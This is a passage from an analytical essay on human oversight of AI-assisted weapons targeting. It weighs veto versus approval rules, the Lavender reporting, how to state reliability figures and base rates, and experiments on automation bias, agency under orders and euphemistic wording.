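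An operator too busy to examine 40 proposals may also be too busy to veto them, so a strict rule gives weak protection when the machine fires by default. A permissive rule with an approval button is safer in one respect, because she has to act before each attack and might notice an error. But the pilots' record when asked for consent is a reason not to count on her noticing.

Approving, vetoing and monitoring are different actions, so a strict test of framing would keep the machine and the rule the same and change only the description of the operator's role. For example, "The system will fire unless you stop it" and "You can stop the system before it fires" are both true of a weapons battery whose operator has a veto. The first wording might make the operator watch more closely, and the second might make her feel that she has more control than she does. This is a guess, because none of the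 experiments discussed here compared such descriptions.

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, has studied descriptions of oversight with more suitable participants. In survey experiments, officers at American war colleges read about military uses of AI that differed in the type of oversight, among other features, and reported how much they trusted and supported them. Because the officers only read about the systems and didn't use them, any differences in their answers came from the descriptions. But human oversight gives people powers they would otherwise lack, so the descriptions differed in more than wording, and this isn't framing in the strict sense. We also can't tell from an officer's trust in a supervised weapon how many of its proposals he would check.

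Some Israeli intelligence officers have described a similar combination of an approval button and a permissive rule in the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts from six anonymous officers of a system called Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants. According to the report, the army knew that about one in ten of these marks was wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man.

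The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

In both accounts a person approves every attack, but the accounts differ on what that person had to do first. Checking the target's sex can catch a mistake only when the software has marked a woman. If one of the ten errors in the earlier example concerned a woman, an officer could look at all 100 proposals in 33 minutes and still approve nine wrong attacks, and the record would show that he had personally approved each one.

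The officers' accounts are anonymous, and outsiders can't easily check them. But the army's description of its directives doesn't refute them, because the officers described practice, which may differ from the written duty. Logs of how long analysts spent on each proposal, and how many they rejected, would be better evidence than either source.

### Control, judgment or attention

The rival phrases in the international debate also imply different predictions about how operators will behave. Supporters of "meaningful human control" generally expect a person to do badly if the machine chooses the target and leaves little time to object. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey sets out what they would require instead: the person should know the situation in the target area at the time of the attack, be able to notice changes, take an active part in the decision, have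 time to deliberate, and be able to call the attack off quickly.

Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns on these weapons. He rejects a short veto because he expects time pressure to suppress doubt and strengthen automation bias. He also argues that letting attacks go ahead unless somebody intervenes undermines the law's presumptions in favour of civilians. If the law requires treating a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian, the 40 unexamined proposals should lapse by default, at least where people are the targets.

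He also considers it unacceptable for an operator to simply approve a machine's choice, but he has less evidence for this. He cites Cummings's research on Tomahawk missiles as showing that operators who approved a computer's solutions became less accurate when the computer was wrong. If he means the test with the printed tables, the students in it chose from a ranked list, which is closer to an arrangement he thinks could be acceptable if the operator has enough time and attention to deliberate.

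American officials agree with Sharkey that having a person press a button guarantees very little. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US statement to the UN expert group about an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve its recommendations. The delegation argued that such an operator exercises little if any judgment. It concluded that automation can put human judgment into effect, which makes the decisions of designers, testers and commanders more important than the final button press.

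Firlej and Taeihagh note that American policy nevertheless returns to direct control when something goes wrong. A weapon that can't complete an engagement as its operator intended should request further input or end the engagement. If the operator doesn't respond, the attack stops, even though the weapon is autonomous.

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) develops the American position for the US Army War College. He rejects the usual labels for a person in, on or out of "the loop", because whether somebody is in the loop depends on where one draws it. He wants the Pentagon to define appropriate judgment across the whole engagement, mainly through what people must do before they activate a weapon. Trained and certified staff would plan the mission, and a commander with the right authority would release the weapon. A checklist would cover where the weapon may fly and attack, and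 how long it may operate without human contact. Commanders would remain responsible for mistakes and would have to report and investigate them.

If Deveraux is right, good limits should prevent more wrong attacks than a hurried person at a console. Suppose his checklist reduced the number of wrong attacks from 10 in every 100 proposals to 2. The 40 proposals the operator doesn't examine would then contain fewer than one wrong attack on average. Without the checklist, the operator would have to examine 92 of the 100 proposals to get the same result. But the limits might also exclude some lawful targets. Planners also can't foresee everything that will change after launch, which is why Sharkey insists on awareness at the time of the attack.

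Deveraux goes too far when he proposes to redefine the loop so that no weapon could be outside human control. An operator can't learn anything about her job from a phrase that would be true whatever she did. His checklist is much more useful, because an inspector could check whether a staff had followed it and whether staffs that followed it made fewer mistakes.

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, finds the word "meaningful" vague and too passive, since somebody can have a kill switch and never touch it. He proposes "mindful" human control, in which the operator is present, conscious and undistracted, and recognizes when bias or tiredness might be affecting her judgment. On this view, two operators with the same switch could perform very differently, and a rule that specifies only the switch doesn't account for this.

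He offers no experimental evidence that the word "mindful" changes behaviour, and a tired crew might read it on a card and carry on as before. His suggestion about equipment is more promising. An interface could block approval until the operator had used other sources to confirm that no civilians were near the target. An order requiring the same check would also be more specific than "be mindful" about what the operator has to do.

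Such checks take time. Suppose 10 of 100 proposals are wrong. A quick look catches half the errors and lets the operator examine 60 proposals, while a forced check catches every error but lets her examine only 30. With a veto, unexamined attacks go ahead, so 7 wrong attacks take place whichever method she uses. With approval, unexamined attacks lapse, so the forced check prevents the 3 wrong attacks that a quick look would allow, but 27 more correct attacks lapse. The forced check is then worth using only if a wrong attack is more than nine times as bad as a missed correct one.

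## How the system is described: reliability figures, labels and specifications

An operator can't sensibly divide her time between proposals unless she knows how often the software is wrong. On her first day she has no experience with the system, so she relies on its specification, usually through a manual or an instructor who has read it. The specification affects how much weight she gives a "hostile" tag, and so which contacts reach the threshold in her orders, even though it doesn't set the rules for when she may fire.

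### What "95 per cent accurate" leaves out

One edition of a manual might describe the warship's software as "95 per cent accurate" and the next as "wrong once in 20". Both mean that the software classifies 19 of every 20 contacts correctly. Neither gives the operator the probability that a particular tag is right, which she needs when the tag appears.

That probability depends on how many of the contacts are hostile. Suppose the software tags 95 per cent of hostile contacts (its hit rate) and wrongly tags 5 per cent of the others (its false-alarm rate). On one patrol the ship meets 1,000 contacts, of which 20 are hostile. The software tags 19 of the 20, but it also tags 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Of the 68 tags the operator sees, 28 per cent are correct.

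| Hostile contacts per 1,000 | Correct tags | False tags | Share of tags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |

The software is 95 per cent accurate in every row. An operator who reads "wrong once in 20" could easily take it to mean that one tag in 20 is wrong, but on this patrol nearly three in four tags are wrong. The absence of a tag is much better evidence, since only one of the 932 contacts that the software leaves untagged is hostile.

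In drills where half the contacts are hostile, 95 per cent of the tags would be right, which would seem to confirm her reading of the manual.

If her orders require 95 per cent certainty, the odds that the contact is hostile must reach 19 to 1. On this patrol a tag brings them only to 19 to 49. She needs other evidence that is at least 49 times as common among hostile contacts as among harmless ones, and whose errors are unrelated to the software's. A steep dive toward the ship might be enough, but a missing transponder reply probably wouldn't be, since civilian transponders fail too.

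A single accuracy figure also does not show which mistakes the software makes. Suppose a manufacturer tests two products on equal numbers of hostile and harmless contacts. The first has a hit rate of 99 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 9 per cent, while the second has rates of 91 per cent and 1 per cent. Both are 95 per cent accurate on the test. On the patrol with 20 hostile contacts among 1,000, only 18 per cent of the first product's hostile tags would be right, compared with 65 per cent of the second's. A program that never tagged anything would be 98 per cent accurate on that patrol but would miss every hostile contact.

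No single office can tell the operator how often a hostile tag will be right. The manufacturer can measure hit and false-alarm rates, but only a headquarters can estimate how many contacts in a given area will be hostile. Together they could put a line on the operator's card such as "In these waters, expect about 3 in 10 hostile tags to be right." The figure would go out of date as soon as fighting broke out, because a larger share of contacts would then be hostile and the same tag would be more likely to be right. A card with two lines, one for patrol and one for open hostilities, would at least remind the operator that the tag's reliability changes.

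### The same reliability as good news or bad news

Describing an aid as right 95 per cent of the time rather than wrong 5 per cent of the time is attribute framing, like labelling beef as lean instead of fatty. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this kind of wording matters.

Septiari and Goedono (2019), in *Does Attribute Framing Exist in Audit Decision Aid?*, gave 56 undergraduates an auditing scenario with a recommendation from a decision aid. Some students read a positive statement of the aid's reliability and others a negative one, and the wording influenced their final decisions. The students may have had little else to base a decision on, so the description of the aid could easily have influenced them more than it would a practising auditor.

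Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a different result for driving in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*. They put 30 people, nearly all students, in a simulator with an automated car. Before each trip, a screen described the car's system in positive or negative terms. For the best system, the positive version read "an absolutely high chance of driving task success" and the negative one "an absolutely low chance of driving task failure". About a minute later, the car approached a junction in fog and suggested braking or driving on, and the participant had seven seconds to choose.

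The framing had no significant effect on whether people followed the suggestion, how fast they responded or how much they trusted the system. Average trust was slightly higher after the negative description (3.56 out of 5) than after the positive one (3.47).

The system's suggestions were right 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the time, depending on the group, and participants followed them 100, 76 and 52 per cent of the time. These figures are almost exactly what one would expect from people who looked at the road and ignored the suggestions. Participants made the right choice on about 98 per cent of trips, so they followed the good suggestions and rejected nearly all of the bad ones. A description of the system had little chance to change their decisions because they could see the right choice through the windscreen.

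Trust ratings are a better sign of how participants saw the system, and these did fall as reliability fell, from 4.05 to 3.40 to 3.09. However, the description changed along with the reliability, and participants with the worst system also read that its chance of success was low. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of what participants learned at the junction. Participants with the perfect system also reported being less aware of the situation than the others did, which is a reason for caution about equipment with a very favourable specification.

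Leaving reliability out of the manual doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands for the claim that people are insensitive to an automated system's reliability unless they get an accurate description of it or feedback on its performance. A warship's operator may get very little feedback, because when a tagged contact turns away, she often never finds out what it was. She could serve for years without learning that most of her tags were false.

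### Warnings that work, and why

A manual can also stress an aid's benefits or the risks of relying on it too much. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested both approaches on volunteers searching breast scans for a mass. The volunteers had no medical background, but the researchers trained them to recognize the few masses used in the study. On some scans, software appeared to have drawn a red box around a suspicious area. Volunteers had ten seconds to answer.

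By design, only 57 per cent of the boxes surrounded a real mass. The others were either in the wrong place on a scan that contained a mass or on a scan that contained none.

In the first experiment, 20 people read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers. Another 20 read that the boxes "are likely to cause you to miss a cancer if it is incorrectly used". This warning was in bold red type and appeared again before the test began, but it made no detectable difference. Both groups missed more masses when the box was in the wrong place than when there was no box.

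For the second experiment, Kunar and Watson recruited 40 new volunteers and wrote much stronger texts. One group read that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were, and was told to use them. The other read that the boxes were often incorrect, and was told "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them" (CAD stands for computer-aided detection). When the box was wrong, the warned group missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the group told to use the boxes. When the box was right, the warned group missed no more cancers than the other group.

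The evidence for each reduction was weak on its own, but the difference was much clearer in a measure that combined both kinds of error. In a third experiment, where only one scan in ten contained a cancer, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but not misses. Of the three experiments, this one is most like a patrol on which few contacts are hostile.

One of the strong texts told people to use the boxes and the other told them not to. In a military order, that difference would be a rule change with a warning attached. A drafter can't tell from the results whether the warning alone would have been enough.

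It is also odd that telling volunteers to ignore the boxes didn't worsen their performance when the boxes were right. If they had obeyed completely, they should have lost the benefit of the correct boxes. They evidently didn't, and Kunar and Watson suggest that a bright box draws the eye whatever people intend. The instruction may have worked because people only partly followed it, looking inside the box and then beyond it. A navy could hardly rely on such partial obedience by putting "ignore the hostile tag" in an order. Some operators would take the order literally and lose the software's help, and a court might also read it literally after an accident.

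An instruction such as "Look at the whole track before you accept the tag" would directly require the useful part of that behaviour. The designer could also enforce it by having the console hold back the tag for a second or two, if the crew had the time. Kunar and Watson describe earlier research in which readers missed fewer cancers when the boxes appeared after they had examined the scan than when the scan and boxes appeared together.

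Another option is to explain how the aid works. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people an imperfect decision aid for a simplified task of avoiding collisions between ships. Participants who learned from the instructions which features of the situation the aid considered were more likely to follow its advice and performed better.

Following the advice more often helps only when the advice is better than what people would have done alone, so the same explanation might have produced more mistakes with a worse aid. But a description of what goes into a tag can also help an operator work out which information is new. Suppose her manual included this note: "The tag is based on speed, height and course. It does not take account of radio calls." She would know that a radio call from the pilot is new evidence, and that the contact's speed is not, because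 the tag already takes it into account. A similar note about what the algorithm left out might have helped the students in Cummings and Guerlain's Tomahawk missile study, though nobody tested that.

### Calling it "AI"

An operator learns a system's name before she sees any reliability figures. Wood and colleagues argue that writers on military technology should avoid the word "AI" as far as possible and name the particular system they mean. Their main reason is that a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another.

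The examples given by Wood and colleagues show how much the term "AI" covers. MetaConstellation, from the software company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. Some of its functions rely on models trained on data, but it can also send an alert when a user-defined condition is met. Clearview AI has a much narrower function. It matches faces against billions of images that the company collected from the internet, and Wood and colleagues consider its overall reliability unclear. An officer who hears only that "the AI" has found a match doesn't know whether several independent sensors agree or one photograph looks like another.

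Wood and colleagues' argument is about debate and regulation, and they offer no experiment on how the word affects users. The argument seems at least as strong for operators. An operator can't tell from "AI assessment: hostile" what might have gone wrong, while "Hostile: speed and height match missile profile" lets her check the speed and height and reminds her that a fast business jet might match the profile too.

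The second label would probably lead to better decisions, but it contains more information, so an improvement wouldn't be a framing effect. To test the word itself, a researcher would have to call the same tag an "AI classification" for some operators and a "computer classification" for others, with the same explanation of how it works. None of the experiments described here did that. Any effect could also be short-lived, because after a few hundred drills an operator's opinion of the tag should depend much more on its record than on its name.

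### What people assume when nobody gives an error rate

Public opinion research gives some idea of what readers assume about a system's reliability when the description omits it, though it measures citizens' preferences, not operators' conduct.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* reports a survey experiment on 999 American adults in June 2022. Participants read about a UN-mandated force preparing to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could send a drone whose human pilot would choose the target or one whose computer program would. Participants then said which drone they preferred the commander to use.

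When the text gave no figures for the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, only 7 per cent of participants chose the autonomous drone. Other groups read that data from past operations showed the risk to be equal for both drones, somewhat higher for the piloted drone, or much higher for the piloted drone. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled when the risks were equal, and rose another tenfold when the piloted drone's risk was somewhat higher. These ratios imply that support rose from 7 per cent to roughly 13 per cent, and then to about 60 per cent. A much higher risk for the piloted drone had no significant further effect.

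Each group received different facts, so this isn't framing either. But the group without figures evidently didn't treat the two drones as equally accurate. A separate sample of 300 people read the same text, which gave no basis for estimating the risk of misidentification, and put that risk at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one.

People who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone, so beliefs about error were not the only reason for the aversion. Telling people that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no significant difference, although most people in another sample thought it would be harder to assign legal responsibility for deaths caused by the autonomous drone.

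Some new operators may arrive with similar assumptions, since they were members of the public until recently. If the manual omits the error rate, they will keep those assumptions until experience corrects them, which may never happen. This gives contractors a commercial reason to publish the figures if their product is accurate, and to call it "advanced" instead if it isn't.

### Cadets who seemed to ignore the labels

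All this assumes that people pay attention to the machine. In experiments at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024, labels styled like those of an AI vision system had no statistically significant effect on decisions to shoot.

The participants were 81 officer cadets, most in their third year. Each played a gunner who controlled a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away and covered colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They were ordered to fire only on "positive identification of hostile intent". They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared and took out a weapon, a camera or a phone, and they clicked a mouse to shoot. Some clips had correct labels on the screen, some had incorrect labels and some had none.

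After the labels showed no effect on the first 54 cadets, the researchers suspected that everything in the clips was too easy to see. They darkened and blurred the footage for another 27 cadets. Correct decisions fell from 78 to 69 per cent, but the labels still made no significant difference.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer two explanations. The briefing had warned cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to disregard them. People may also trust their own eyes more than an unfamiliar machine. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the other labels after noticing one that was wrong.

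The cadets were right to stop relying on the labels. Correct and incorrect labels appeared equally often in the experiment, so a label was no better than a coin toss, and a gunner who followed the labels would have done much worse than these cadets did. The result is reassuring because it shows that officer cadets can disregard worthless advice after a warning, but it can't show what they would do with a system that was right 19 times out of 20.

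Not all of the clips seem to have been easy. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* includes a statistical model of the decisions. For clear footage of a man in military clothing with an incorrect label, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent when he held a rifle and 32 per cent when he held a camera. In the blurred footage, the figures were 87 and 20 per cent. The camera had an unusual shape, and most cadets apparently took it for a weapon and fired.

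The same paper nevertheless concludes that the cadets were hesitant to shoot. It reports that in clear footage they were right 96 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 69 per cent of the time when they should have fired, which contradicts the model. The percentages make more sense if they describe the cadets' choices, meaning that 96 per cent of their decisions to hold fire were correct and 69 per cent of their shots were. On that reading, nearly a third of the people they shot were holding a camera or a phone, and the cadets were too quick to shoot in the camera clips.

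So a good label could have prevented many mistakes. But the model estimated one average effect of labels across all the clips in a series, which would tend to average out the benefit of a label that helped with the strange camera but was redundant with the rifle.

The second round was also small. In the blurred clips of the man with a rifle, the model's estimate of correct decisions was 70 per cent with no label, 87 per cent with an incorrect label and 90 per cent with a correct one. Perhaps any label made cadets look harder or feel readier to fire. The gap could also be chance, since it wasn't statistically significant and comes from 27 people who each saw six clips of that series. An experiment of this size could have missed an effect that would matter a great deal on a battlefield.

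Cadets' own accounts suggest that the labels had some influence on their decisions. In the blurred round, cadets reported a positive influence in 38 per cent of responses to correct labels and a negative influence in 45 per cent of responses to incorrect ones. They were also very confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones, and were more confident when the footage was blurred.

### Why advice moves some people and not others

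The volunteers who searched scans made more mistakes when the software was wrong, even after a strong warning. The drivers and the cadets mostly seemed to decide for themselves. The table lists the main differences between the tasks.

| Experiment | Participants | Their own evidence | Share of advice that was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kunar and Watson | Volunteers with brief training | A small mass somewhere in a scan, 10 seconds | 57% of boxes |
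| Li and colleagues | Mostly students | A simulated junction in fog, 7 seconds | 100%, 75% or 50% |
| Australian Army | Officer cadets | A person on video, about 20 seconds | 50% of labels |

The difference in samples probably matters least. The cadets had military training, but only 10 of the 81 had operated a remote weapon, so most of them, like the volunteers, were new to the task.

The evidence participants could see for themselves differed much more. A driver can see whether somebody is crossing the road, but a volunteer with ten seconds has to find the mass before judging it, and a box determines where she looks first. This kind of advice is hard to disregard because it takes effect before the person has formed an opinion. The cadets' labels, by contrast, appeared next to a person they were already watching.

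How much advice should influence people also depends on its quality. If software is right equally often about hostile and harmless contacts, a "hostile" label multiplies the odds that a contact is hostile by the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones. If the software is right half the time, the label multiplies the odds by 1 and should not affect the operator's judgement. At 75 per cent accuracy it multiplies them by 3, and at 95 per cent by 19. Experiments with random labels should therefore give different results from experiments with highly accurate ones, even if the participants in both respond sensibly.

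This makes some apparent over-reliance look more reasonable. In Kunar and Watson's second experiment, 80 of the 100 scans with a cancer had a box somewhere, compared with 25 of the 100 without. A scan with a box was therefore more likely to contain a cancer, and a volunteer who had worked this out would have been right to report more cancers on those scans. That reasoning could explain some of the extra false alarms, but it can't explain why people in the first experiment missed more masses when the box was in the wrong place. They seem to have stopped searching too early because of the box.

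People can also give too little weight to good advice, whether it comes from a machine or a person. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had participants screen X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. They found a high rate of disuse for both advisers, so a cadet who ignores advice labelled "AI" might also have ignored it from a human spotter.

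The warship's operator has less information than the drivers or the cadets. She can't see the aircraft, and her own evidence may come from the same radar return as the tag. She also expects the software to be good, since the navy bought it. Under these conditions, a tag should influence her most, and a misleading description of its accuracy could do the most harm. If she believes that 95 per cent of hostile tags are right when the true figure is 28 per cent, she could follow her orders exactly and fire on 49 harmless contacts in one patrol.

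## Orders, permissions and the vocabulary of killing

An operator who knows exactly how far to trust a "hostile" tag still needs an order before she can act on her judgment. The verb in that order determines whether she must fire or may fire, and a word such as "engage" usually describes what she does to the people in the aircraft. Lawyers choose these words for their legal meaning. Evidence about the words' psychological effect comes mostly from laboratory experiments in which people gave one another electric shocks, or from surveys about other people's misconduct.

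### "Shall fire" and "may fire"

"Shall" creates a duty and "may" gives permission. "Is authorized to" normally means the same as "may". Replacing "may" with "shall" therefore changes the rule, sometimes substantially, even if the required level of certainty stays the same.

Suppose the order covers any contact that is at least 70 per cent likely to be hostile, but the operator prefers to wait until she is 90 per cent sure. Under "may" she can wait, because a permission sets only the lowest certainty at which she can fire, but under "shall" she must fire at 70 per cent. In the signal detection model, with d at 2 and half the contacts hostile, changing "may" to "shall" raises the share of hostile contacts she engages from 46 to 72 per cent and the share of non-hostile contacts she engages from 1.8 to 7.7 per cent.

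A commander who writes "may" gives up some control over the threshold for firing, but lets the operator hold fire for reasons the commander didn't foresee. For example, an enemy aircraft might already be turning for home.

Software has no discretion unless somebody programs it. If a designer builds an autonomous battery around an order that crews "may engage" contacts above 70 per cent, the simplest program fires every time a contact passes 70 per cent. This turns "may" into "shall" without anyone deciding to change the rule. If crews had been waiting for 90 per cent, the battery would make more than four times as many false engagements as they did. To prevent this, the drafters would have to write down the restraint they had previously left to the crew.

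A strict test of framing must change the wording without changing the operator's duty. "You may engage" and "You are authorized to engage" permit the same shots, but "authorized" could suggest that someone senior has already considered the matter and approves. A nervous operator might even take "ENGAGEMENT AUTHORIZED" on her screen as an instruction. Drafters can also shift emphasis between an existing right and an existing duty, as American commanders did with self-defence after the attack on USS Stark in 1987.

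### How acting under orders feels

The verb may matter partly because orders may weaken people's sense of agency, the feeling of causing something through their own actions. People who have just hurt somebody have a motive to understate their responsibility, so psychologists often measure agency indirectly. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they moved deliberately than when the movement was involuntary. Researchers therefore treat a longer estimate as a sign of weaker agency.

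Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, used this measure with pairs of volunteers who took turns harming each other for money. In some rounds, the person at the keyboard freely chose whether to harm her partner, by taking money in one group and by giving a painful shock in another. In other rounds, an experimenter stood beside her and told her which key to press.

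| Measure | Free choice | Under orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average estimated delay, first experiment | 370 ms | 437 ms |
| Average estimated delay, second experiment | 366 ms | 424.5 ms |
| Self-rated responsibility, second experiment | 87% | 35% |

The brain's early electrical response to the tone was also about a quarter smaller under orders. Even when free to choose, volunteers gave shocks in about half the rounds of the first experiment and a third of those in the second.

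Orders lengthened the estimates whether or not the action caused harm. By analogy, an order to hold fire might weaken an operator's sense of agency as much as an order to fire does, so the result is no reason to think that mandatory wording makes people more aggressive.

Other experiments have had mixed results. With 27 participants, *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* found no significant overall difference in estimated delays between free and ordered actions, although a sample that small could miss a modest one. *Only giving orders?* did find the difference, and showed that it did not arise merely because an order adds an extra event to each round. In its first experiment, people who gave orders also showed a weaker sense of agency than people who chose and acted for themselves. This might be only because they made no movement themselves. But if the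 effect is real, a chain of command could produce a shot for which neither the commander nor the operator feels fully responsible.

Soldiers might react differently, since following orders is part of their job. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared 38 first-year officer cadets in Belgium with 39 civilian students, all men. The civilians again judged the delay as longer under orders. The cadets showed no significant difference, and for both groups it didn't matter whether a uniformed captain or a civilian scientist gave the orders. A second study compared 28 first-year cadets, 27 privates and 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training. Only the senior cadets, like the civilians, judged the delay as longer under orders.

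Caspar and colleagues conclude that military hierarchy weakens agency even when soldiers are free to choose, and that officer training may restore it. The first conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data, because the researchers standardized each person's estimates against that person's own average, which removes most of the information about whether one group felt less agency overall. It is safer to conclude that free and ordered actions felt more alike to privates and first-year cadets than to the other groups. Training as an explanation for the senior cadets' results is also tentative, because the study did not follow anyone over time and the seniors were much better educated than the privates. If the pattern carries over to a warship, "may" and "shall" could feel different to the officer in charge but almost the same to an enlisted operator at the console.

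The verb could affect firing in this way only if a written "shall" felt to operators the way the experimenter's orders felt to the volunteers. That is doubtful, because the experimenter stood over the volunteers and dictated every key press, whereas an operator told that she "shall engage" contacts at least 95 per cent likely to be hostile still has to judge each contact herself.

Weaker agency would then have to change when the operator fires, and the shock experiments can't show this either. Caspar and colleagues could not test whether a strong sense of agency helps people resist illegitimate orders, because hardly anyone disobeyed. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, officer cadets showed a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when they did so to spare someone else. People can evidently refuse an order without a particularly strong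 sense of agency, so the connection between agency and disobedience is unlikely to be simple.

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) designed a task closer to operating a weapon, in which 31 Belgian military cadets played drone operators. The cadets saw the positions of friendly troops and, in two-thirds of rounds, one enemy. If they left the enemy alone, five friendly troops died, but attacking could kill friendly troops nearby. The cadets worked without help, with processed information, or with a recommendation from the system. The researchers predicted that more help would weaken the cadets' sense of agency and responsibility, and that they would then attack more often. The researchers presented the study mainly as a trial of the method, so it does not settle whether a weaker sense of agency leads to more attacks.

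*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction*, by Salatino, Prével and colleagues, describes a later version designed by the same group. This version added risks to civilians and infrastructure, and gave participants either 4 or 15 seconds to decide, with or without AI advice. Both designs vary the machine's part in the decision but not the wording of the operator's orders, so even a clear increase in attacks with AI advice would not show that the word "shall" has the same effect.

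### Names for people and names for acts

The best-known experiment on dehumanizing labels dates from 1975. Albert Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson had students punish groups of people for poor decisions by choosing an electric shock from level 1 to level 10. No one actually received the shocks. Beforehand, some students overheard an assistant describe the group as perceptive and understanding, others heard that its members were an animalistic, rotten bunch, and a third set heard no description. Students chose the strongest shocks for the groups with the degrading label and the weakest for those with the flattering one.

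This experiment is more relevant to weapons than an opinion survey, because the students believed they were hurting people. But the labels also described the group's character, and some students may have concluded that a rotten bunch deserved harsher punishment. An operator who reads "track 4171" learns nothing bad about the people aboard, although she isn't reminded that they are people. She also has to decide whether to fire at all, while the students decided how severely to punish.

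Webber (2014) argues that weaknesses in earlier studies make it uncertain whether dehumanization causes the harmful behaviour that accompanies it. Webber's own experiments had people kill insects that were made to seem more or less human. This design tests causation better, but killing insects is very different from shooting down an airliner.

Euphemism renames the act rather than the victim. MyEducator's textbook *Ethics and Social Psychology* quotes Bandura's claim that people behave much more cruelly when an assault has a sanitized label. If this held for trained crews, it would be a serious objection to words like "engage". Larger recent experiments support a weaker claim, that euphemism affects how people judge an act they read about.

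In experiments with 1,906 US residents, *Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) found that people judged an action more favourably when a pleasant term replaced an unpleasant one, such as "enhanced interrogation" for "torture". A conference summary with the same title adds that a more detailed description of the action reduced the effect but did not remove it. Readers generally did not consider the softer wording dishonest, so they had little reason to guard against it.

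*Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments* found similar results for bribery and fraud. Across its studies, which had 3,081 participants, softer labels made the offences seem less serious and made people less motivated to punish them.

Participants in these experiments judged someone else's conduct, so their closest military counterparts are investigators and politicians. A board of inquiry that reads about "the unintended engagement of a civil air track" might treat a crew more leniently than one that reads "the ship shot down an airliner". Such leniency could eventually affect operators too, if they learned that certain mistakes bring only mild consequences.

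The effect of the word "engage" on the operator herself is harder to predict. She has heard it in hundreds of drills and knows that it means firing a missile, so it may no longer soften the act for her. The dilemmas in which "kill" and "save" led to different choices are closer to her situation, but those choices were hypothetical. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* measured decisions to fire more directly. People in a simulated drone mission classified ambiguous images, received advice that was secretly random, and then chose whether to launch a missile. The study tested the influence of advice, and nobody seems to have run a comparable one that varies only the vocabulary.

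### The dispute over "unintended engagement"

Lawyers object to technical terms for a reason that doesn't depend on operators' psychology. Kgomosotho's *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles* (2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI, warns that new terms can weaken existing legal duties. A main example is "unintended engagement". Directive 3000.09 uses the term for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

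Kgomosotho points out that the term appears in no treaty on the law of war and argues that most of the events it describes would be indiscriminate attacks. The law prohibits such attacks outright, so a policy of "minimizing" them implies that some number is acceptable. The term also shifts attention from an attack's effects to the intent behind it, and makes a possible crime sound like a technical fault.

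Defenders of the term reply that the law already allows for honest mistakes. Kgomosotho answers that this allowance depends on whether a reasonable commander could have made the same mistake in good faith after taking all feasible precautions. A machine has no good faith or judgment to examine, so its errors should not be excused in the same way. This argument leaves open how to judge the people who chose to rely on the machine, who may well have acted reasonably.

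The argument is too broad because it treats nearly every unintended engagement as an indiscriminate attack. A crew that shoots down one of its own helicopters has made an unintended engagement but has not attacked civilians. An attack is also not necessarily indiscriminate when a crew aims at what it reasonably believes is an enemy bomber. Armed forces need a term that covers all these errors if they want to count and prevent them.

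Kgomosotho is right, though, that a term as broad as "unintended engagement" can hide the difference between a lawful accident and a crime. A report of three unintended engagements could mean that the weapon hit three friendly drones or three buses full of civilians. Listing what the weapon hit, and whether investigators think the attack broke the law, would remove most of the ambiguity without dropping the term.

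Kgomosotho also objects to "AI decision-making", because the law assigns decisions about force to people, and warns that users who think a system can make lawful decisions may stop reviewing its work. This is a prediction about behaviour, but a manufacturer can change "AI decision: hostile" to "AI estimate: hostile" on the screen before anyone tests it, because "estimate" is more accurate and just as easy to use.

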